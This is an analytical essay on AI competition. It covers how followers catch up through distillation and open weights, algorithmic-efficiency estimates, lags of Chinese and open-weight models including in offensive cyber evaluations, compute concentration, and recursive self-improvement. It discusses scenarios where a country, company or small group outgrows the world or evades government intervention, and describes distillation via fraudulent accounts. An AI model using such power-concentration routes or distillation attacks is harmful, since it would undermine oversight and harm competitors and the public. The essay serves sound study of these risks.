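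A developer could get part of the benefit without refusing to sell anything. If it gave each new model to its own product teams three months before anyone else, those teams would always be three months ahead of the customers they compete with. The security delays in 2026 were about this long, so the idea is plausible. Whether the advantage would grow over time depends on how much a product team can do in three months that its competitors cannot quickly copy.

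### How followers catch up

Much of what a follower needs to know is public. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and every major competitor now uses it. According to Korinek and Vipra, most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Competition has since made them more secretive.

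Even a secretive developer gives away information when it shows that a capability is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The announcement included a graph showing that o1 performed better with more compute for thinking. Davidson believes this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which briefly had the highest-ranked model in March 2024. But larger companies can also hire from smaller ones, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection's staff. Spies and hackers can steal unpublished knowledge, and Davidson thinks both are hard to stop. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects this to change once AI systems replace human researchers, because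 no employee would then know the important secrets and nobody could place a human spy among the researchers. If that is right, followers would lose two ways of catching up at about the time the leader's research sped up.

Distillation lets a follower learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT but took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not by itself produce a better one, so a follower that relied on it alone would stay behind.

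American developers say that Chinese companies distill their models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). By September, it had attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

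We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of a model's ability came from them. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that when Americans made the accusation about Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Distillation may well have helped, but it is probably not the whole explanation.

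Open-weight models help followers even more, because followers can run and modify them. A developer that is behind often has a good reason to publish its weights. Meta's first Llama model was clearly below the frontier in February 2023, and Korinek and Vipra think giving it away was the only way for Meta to matter in the market. Meta could afford to do this because it earned its money from advertising. Leaders have less reason to publish their weights, so open models mostly help followers get close to the frontier and rarely put them ahead of it.

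### How quickly does a known capability become cheaper?

Followers also benefit from waiting. Developers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the necessary compute falls in a year. If it is 10×, matching a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take 1,000 chips a year later, for a training run of the same length.

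*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's index fell for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores, the study found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The compute requirement fell by a median of 16× a year across the scores, and by almost 60× a year in a weighted average.

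These estimates vary widely between scores, with one at about 2× a year and another at nearly 30,000×. In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic said that this spread made the method unreliable and that developers of newer models were more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. The author did not trust the exact figures either and settled on 20×, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2× and 200×. The critic's own forecast for one score worked out at about 13×, so their disagreement was smaller than it first seemed.

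Other estimates are mostly lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests and finds a fall of about 6× a year. Epoch AI estimates overall progress at about 10× a year, including the later stages of training that earlier studies mostly left out. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would mean for a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute, never gets more, and has access to the same methods.

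| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), as listed by Epoch AI | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 9 months |

More recent work has not narrowed this down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, based on research from 2024, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60×. The follower in the table would wait 7 months at one end of Epoch AI's range and 40 months at the other, a large difference for anyone hoping to use a lead.

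The estimates also have a weakness that matters particularly for questions about leads. According to Epoch AI's article, one of its author's own papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Some clearly have better methods than others, and correcting for this might reduce the paper's estimate of the rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

A follower with few chips may also gain less from a new method than a follower with many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. As Epoch AI describes the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the scale of modern models gives a figure of more than 20,000 times, which is uncertain because the experiments stopped far short of that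 scale. But if the pattern holds, an actor that could do only small training runs would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

Improvements that reduce the compute needed for training help the leader too. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute might reach the leader's present level in a year, but by then the leader will have used the same improvements on ten times as many chips. The follower would stay a year behind unless it improved faster than the leader, by getting more compute or by copying what the leader had to discover.

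### A simple model of the two forces

A small equation can show how the loops and the catch-up forces work against each other. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let G be the capability gap, a the yearly rate at which being ahead widens it, and b the yearly rate at which catching up narrows it. Then:

dG/dt = (a − b) × G

The left side is the speed at which the gap changes. If a and b stay constant, a gap that starts at G₀ will be G₀ × e^((a − b)t) after t years, where e is about 2.718. The gap grows if a is larger than b and shrinks if a is smaller. The initial size of the lead doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, so even a small lead will eventually become large if a stays above b.

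Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. The gap then shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year and halves in about 3.5 years, so a gap of 10 points falls to 1.4 points after ten years. Now suppose the leader becomes much better at preventing others from copying it, and b falls to 0.1. The gap then grows at a rate of 0.2 a year, even though the leader's own research and income have not improved. It doubles in about 3.5 years, and the same 10 points become 74 after ten years.

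Secrecy and limits on access therefore matter even if they don't improve the leader's models. A developer lowers b when it stops publishing its methods, prevents distillation, or keeps its best model for internal use. Export controls on chips also lower b, because a follower needs compute to use what it has learned.

One company can't easily lower b by itself, however. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%. According to anonymous sources, DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to copy. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that distillers can buy records of conversations that other people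 had through legitimate accounts. If followers can learn from any of several leading models, how much they can copy depends on the least protected one.

Limiting access can also lower *a*. If the leader in the second example sold so little that *a* fell to 0.05, the gap would shrink again but take about 14 years to halve. A leader therefore benefits most from restrictions that keep out competitors but not paying customers. Requiring customers to prove their identity comes closer to this than withdrawing a model from everyone does.

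In the model, the gap never falls below zero, so a follower can never overtake the leader, although followers have done so repeatedly in AI. The efficiency estimates in the table are not values of *b*, since they also describe progress that helps the leader. Also, *a* may not be constant. Korinek and Vipra describe a loop in which a developer with better models makes faster progress on the next ones. This loop could make *a* rise as the gap grew and turn a gradual process into a sudden one.

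### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country can keep its lead even if its companies keep overtaking one another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, uses an index of concentration that reaches 10,000 when one producer has the whole market. For the organisations that produce frontier models, the index was only about 490 in 2025. The index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all of these models now come from the United States or China. But the two countries were close in 2025, when Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68.

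Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could use its lead to produce almost all of the world's economic output. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene militarily.

Davidson points out that countries have historically doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same, so the American economy would remain about eight times as large as the British one. He thinks this could change once artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed. In his scenario, AGI can do both cognitive and physical work, so a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, then use the extra output they produce to pay for still more. Growth would speed up as the economy got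 larger. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

He models this kind of growth by assuming that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. This gives the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the country's initial output, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. If k is 0.001, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%. After 10 years, the leader produces 150 units and the others 67, so its share has risen from 60% to 69%. After 16 years, it produces 1,500 units to their 111, or 93% of the total. The equation gives infinite output shortly afterwards, which is impossible, so physical limits must slow growth at some point, but the argument still holds if the leader has pulled far enough ahead by then.

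The example treats each side as a closed economy, but countries trade. If the United States had 25% of world output and the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would grow faster than the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson considers such a share plausible. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

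A country that stopped trading would lose goods it cannot make, such as the machines that produce advanced chips. Davidson gives the example of a break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of total output and could still outgrow the others afterwards. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate better terms. But nothing guarantees that both sides would lose equally, which weakens the argument. If the leader depended more on foreign factories than the others depended on its AI, its share could fall below half.

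The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century because they could adopt technologies others had invented. The same would probably happen after AGI. American companies would have plenty of AI labour to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. American AI might show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but this would cost its own companies a lot of money and might send their customers to China.

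In the two-rate model, a government can outgrow the world only if it keeps b low across the entire economy. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort. He considers it most likely if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their controls on AI chips, but it could also happen if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world. Members of the alliance would have to worry that a majority could later exclude the minority in the same way. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

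A single company would have a harder time, though it might be better at keeping its technology to itself. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. He initially expected capital to double only about once a year just after AGI, and thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world this way. He later found this more plausible if AI had first rapidly improved itself. The company would also need to keep the government from intervening.

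Even a very large economic lead might not be permanent. Once the leader had developed nearly everything that is physically possible, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could still keep its advantage by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of these resources would keep its share after the technological race ended. A country with 60% would increase its share only if being first let it take more than 60% of the resources, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

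## Have leads at the frontier been growing or shrinking?

Leads among the top few developers have shrunk over the past few years. They should have grown if being ahead helped a developer more than copying helped its rivals. The best Chinese and open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier by less than a year, with no clear trend in the gap, but the companies that make them have far fewer chips and much less income than the leaders.

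### How long does one developer stay in first place?

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model has led for as long since, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between then and the summer of 2026, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

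These figures count models, and a company's new model often replaces its own previous record holder. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's o1-mini in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025, OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later, and o3-pro, also from OpenAI, then replaced o3. Only two of these four changes moved the lead to a different company. A developer that releases a better model every two months will have short-lived record holders even if no rival comes near it. The 17 changes therefore overstate how often rivals overtook one another.

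Rivals did come close, however. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 2.6 points equals about two months of progress.

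In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, 161 points to 160. ProPakistani reports that it was the first Anthropic model to lead the index since 2024. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro was about 156 to 167, so a one-point lead may not mean Fable 5 was the better model.

Anthropic may have started a longer-lasting lead on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the strongest model on it in mid-June, according to the blogger yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Meta third among developers. Fable 5.2 was first later in the autumn. But three snapshots over about five months are weak evidence, particularly since Artificial Analysis changed its tests during that time.

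### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters to everyone outside the leading companies. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best closed ones, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index (ECI). For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

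This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in measuring a lag. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5, then more than eight months old, had scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if matched with Gemini 3 Pro and eight months behind if matched with GPT-5. A straight line between the two gives about seven months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit trend lines for this reason, although they can hide a recent change of pace.

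The choice of method may also explain why Epoch AI's two figures for 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, do not seem to match. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. But closed models improve in jumps, and the first one to pass a follower's score may pass it by a wide margin. Counting back only to that model's release makes the lag look shorter than the gap in points would suggest.

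The US government's testing body, CAISI, has used trend lines to compare American and Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its estimate combines results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is:

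p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

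DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. They differ from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. CAISI included some that are not public, such as PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on it and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, whereas a developer can choose to report only those on which its model does well.

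This makes CAISI's estimate more believable than DeepSeek's, but CAISI has a stake in the result. It is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates" in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Others have reached very different conclusions. Two weeks before CAISI published its eight-month estimate, Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) reported on a Stanford study.

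Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for another Chinese model. GLM-5.2, from the company also known as Zhipu AI, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. Both overall estimates are close to the historical average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

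### Is the gap different in cybersecurity?

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models only on cybersecurity. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, from beginner to expert level, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, as CAISI also found. The models also attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this exercise, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns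 that its results don't measure the lag in other abilities.

They also did not show whether open-weight developers could match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and CAISI tested this when they jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was the best open-weight model they had tested on cybersecurity but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76%, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. The American models gained the most severe level of control in 20 of the 41 cases, which Kimi K3 never achieved. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

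The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker here than on general tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. If this is right, the safeguards keep followers behind in the abilities that Anthropic most wants to control. But Moonshot denies relying on distillation, and Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had done less training on cybersecurity.

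A newer estimate suggests that the cyber lag has stopped shrinking. In October 2026, the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the lag may not have changed much since the summer.

| Source | Follower | Abilities | Lag |
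|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
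| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Who has the chips and the money?

Countries differ much more in computing power than in the scores of their best models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15%. The share held by governments and universities had shrunk.

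Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar estimate based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese factories are unlikely to close this gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

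Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But these companies rent much of it to others. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. We therefore can't tell from ownership alone which developers have access to the most compute.

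Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tries to estimate how much compute each developer uses. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Allowing for more efficient chips, its compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, or roughly fourfold each year. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

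To illustrate, not forecast, how quickly such a share could grow, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years would be 20% × (4/3)^t, or about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. As the two companies approached the world's total supply, their growth would have to slow unless chip production sped up, and AI companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres.

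Anthropic's growth shows that a follower can still catch up. In both 2024 and 2025, it reportedly spent just over 40% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had passed $65 billion by August. OpenAI has published less about its recent revenue, but its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

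Anthropic used some of its new income to rent computing capacity from a competitor, xAI, agreeing to pay up to $15 billion a year for the entire Colossus 1 site and part of a second site. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and xAI had used the equivalent of perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 in total at the end of 2025. xAI therefore gave up a large part of its existing compute to a rival whose models were earning more, although it also planned to expand its second site. In this case, the feedback loop between revenue and chips helped a company that had been in second place.

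Smaller developers have grown much more slowly. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, while Anthropic's grew tenfold in 2025 alone. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than 450 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Z.ai was only four to six months behind the leaders in capability in the middle of 2026, even though their budgets were much larger. Copying and cheaper training methods probably explain much of why the gap was so small. The leaders' income is not secure either. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth, which gives customers a cheaper alternative. Investors expect Z.ai to grow, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion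 within roughly six months of its stock market listing.

### What do these measures miss?

Most of these comparisons cover only released models, so they can miss a lead that a developer has not made public. For example, the ECI record shows no Anthropic lead between 2024 and June 2026, but Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in April. In CAISI's later tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on five of nine benchmarks, most clearly at writing software exploits, where it scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41%. GPT-5.5 did better on the other four, so Anthropic may not have been ahead overall. Still, the public record of who led in those months could be wrong, and outsiders know even less about models that developers use only internally.

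Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. On a set of high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview scored 95%, but on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Someone who tested only mathematics would conclude that the two were equally capable. Saturation affects the ECI less because its benchmarks differ in difficulty, but Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones as models improve.

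A constant lag can also hide a growing capability gap. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. A follower that stayed seven months behind throughout would therefore have ended up almost twice as many points behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60. yaroslavvb warns that the lag behind a matched model does not measure the distance to the strongest current model.

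Two actors with equally good models may still get very different amounts of work from them. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, American companies could run about seven copies of a model for every one run by Chinese companies. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

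Cheaper models make up for some of this difference. A full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Claude run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far, and more runs help only if some of them succeed. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. Individuals can therefore use last year's abilities, though not on the scale of a large company.

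### Is one actor pulling away, or a small group?

No developer had a clear lead by the autumn of 2026, at least among released models. The top scores were close, and OpenAI lost first place on the ECI to Anthropic despite having had far more compute in 2024 and 2025. The best reason to doubt this conclusion is that companies may have had stronger models they had not released.

There is better evidence that a small group is pulling away from everyone else, but mainly in chips and income. In capability, the best followers' lag has fluctuated within a range of several months. The gap in points has probably grown since 2024 because the frontier has moved faster. Kimi K3's results suggest that this gap is especially large in offensive cybersecurity.

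These lags also describe only the strongest followers. Most countries and companies have no model of their own that comes close to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. They can stay within months of the frontier only because Chinese developers publish their best models, and they still need the hardware to run them. If those developers stopped publishing, or the Chinese government stopped them, most of the world would fall much further behind, even if the gap between American and Chinese models stayed the same.

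Competition among the leading companies gives customers a choice of suppliers, but it does less to limit the power of the government that oversees those companies. Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. In late June 2026, US restrictions covered the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a foreign customer could not have avoided them by switching between the two.

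## How could automated AI research open a gap suddenly?

The leading AI developers were only weeks or months apart in 2026. If AI systems took over most of the research behind new models, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months meant a vastly better system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a small difference in developers' technical skill could then become a large difference in capability and power. The paper gives the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. Whether this would widen the gap between two competitors also depends on how soon the follower speeds up.

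### How AI research could feed on itself

A developer can improve its models by using more chips or by making better use of the chips it has. Algorithmic efficiency measures how well it uses them. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better methods had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

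For a long time, only people looked for these improvements. When a model helps to find them, its work feeds into the next model:

1. The developer uses its best model for research, for example to write code, suggest changes to the training method and run experiments.
2. The research team gets more done, so it finds improvements sooner and algorithmic efficiency rises faster.
3. The developer uses the more efficient methods to train a more capable model on the same chips.
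4. The new model takes over the research and does it better than the old one did.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it helps produce more chips. The software loop is the most likely to be sudden, because a developer can try a new training method on servers it already has, while a chip factory takes years to build. It can also run inside a single company, whereas making advanced chips takes suppliers in several countries, who would share in the gains and could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if nobody added hardware.

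### When would progress keep accelerating?

AI research can feed on itself without speeding up, because the easiest improvements may run out faster than AI gets better at finding new ones. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is the capability of the developer's models, and R is the developer's research effort, which includes human and AI labor as well as compute for experiments. ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

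- The return to research, r, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- The response of research effort to capability, ε(R,C), is the percentage of extra research effort a developer gets from a model that is 1% more capable.
- The response of capability to efficiency, ε(C,A), is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

Suppose these numbers are 0.8, 0.5 and 3. Their product is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If better models then became half as useful for research, the product would fall to 0.6 and the acceleration would end, even if the other two numbers stayed the same.

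The return to research itself depends on how hard it is to keep finding improvements:

r = ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))

Ȧ is the speed at which efficiency improves. The top of the fraction measures how much this speed rises with more research effort, and the bottom measures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. If 1% more effort makes improvements come 1% faster and earlier discoveries make no difference, r is 1. If every 1% gain in efficiency also slows further improvement by 1%, the bottom is 2 and r falls to 0.5. From farming to semiconductors, discoveries have become so much harder that steady progress has required ever more research effort.

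When the product of the three numbers is greater than one, doubling efficiency more than doubles the speed of improvement. If it multiplies the speed by 2.3, the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last (2/2.3), because it requires twice as much improvement. If one doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 10.4 and the one after that 9.1. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

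If doubling efficiency multiplied the speed by only 1.74, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took nearly 14, then one that took nearly 16. Progress would continue but keep slowing unless people added more researchers or chips. A product of exactly one gives steady exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put the actual product below one in September 2026, though they think it is rising.

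### Why full automation may not be enough

By the condition above, machines that can design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote in the 1960s that one would "unquestionably" follow. A developer's AI systems could do all of its research as well and as cheaply as people, and still find improvements more slowly each year because the remaining ones were harder to find.

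A feedback loop that slows over time could still open a large gap. If automation made a developer's research ten times as fast overnight, efficiency would at first double in 1.2 months instead of 12. Even if each later doubling took 15% longer than the one before, the developer would complete more than six doublings in the first year. A rival that had not automated its research would complete one, and would fall behind in efficiency by a factor of more than 32. The developer's pace would return to its old level only after about six years. These numbers are invented, but they show that one large speed-up can be enough to create a sudden lead over a rival that lacks it, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

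The loop can also stall for lack of compute, which researchers need to test their ideas and which AI cannot replace. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If it adds 10,000 AI researchers, it can choose its experiments more carefully but still run only 100 a week. At some point, a better AI researcher would add very little, and ε(R,C) would fall towards zero.

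This limit could matter in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. It is unclear how much having more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. Two of those colleagues, Whitfill and Wu, had tried to measure this in earlier work, but their results were inconclusive.

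AI may also improve only one part of the training process. If two necessary parts use the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.1. Making that part 100 times as efficient reduces the total only to 1.01. The whole process cannot become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while until the parts AI cannot yet improve hold it back.

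Some methods may work only for a developer with enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller:

C = min(A, T) × T

If a leader has 100 units of training compute, T, its capability stops rising at 10,000, however good its methods become. A follower with 10 units stops at 100. The shortage of chips ends the acceleration for both, but the leader ends up with 100 times the follower's capability from only ten times the compute. The real relationship between compute and capability is probably less extreme. A developer short of chips would also have a reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

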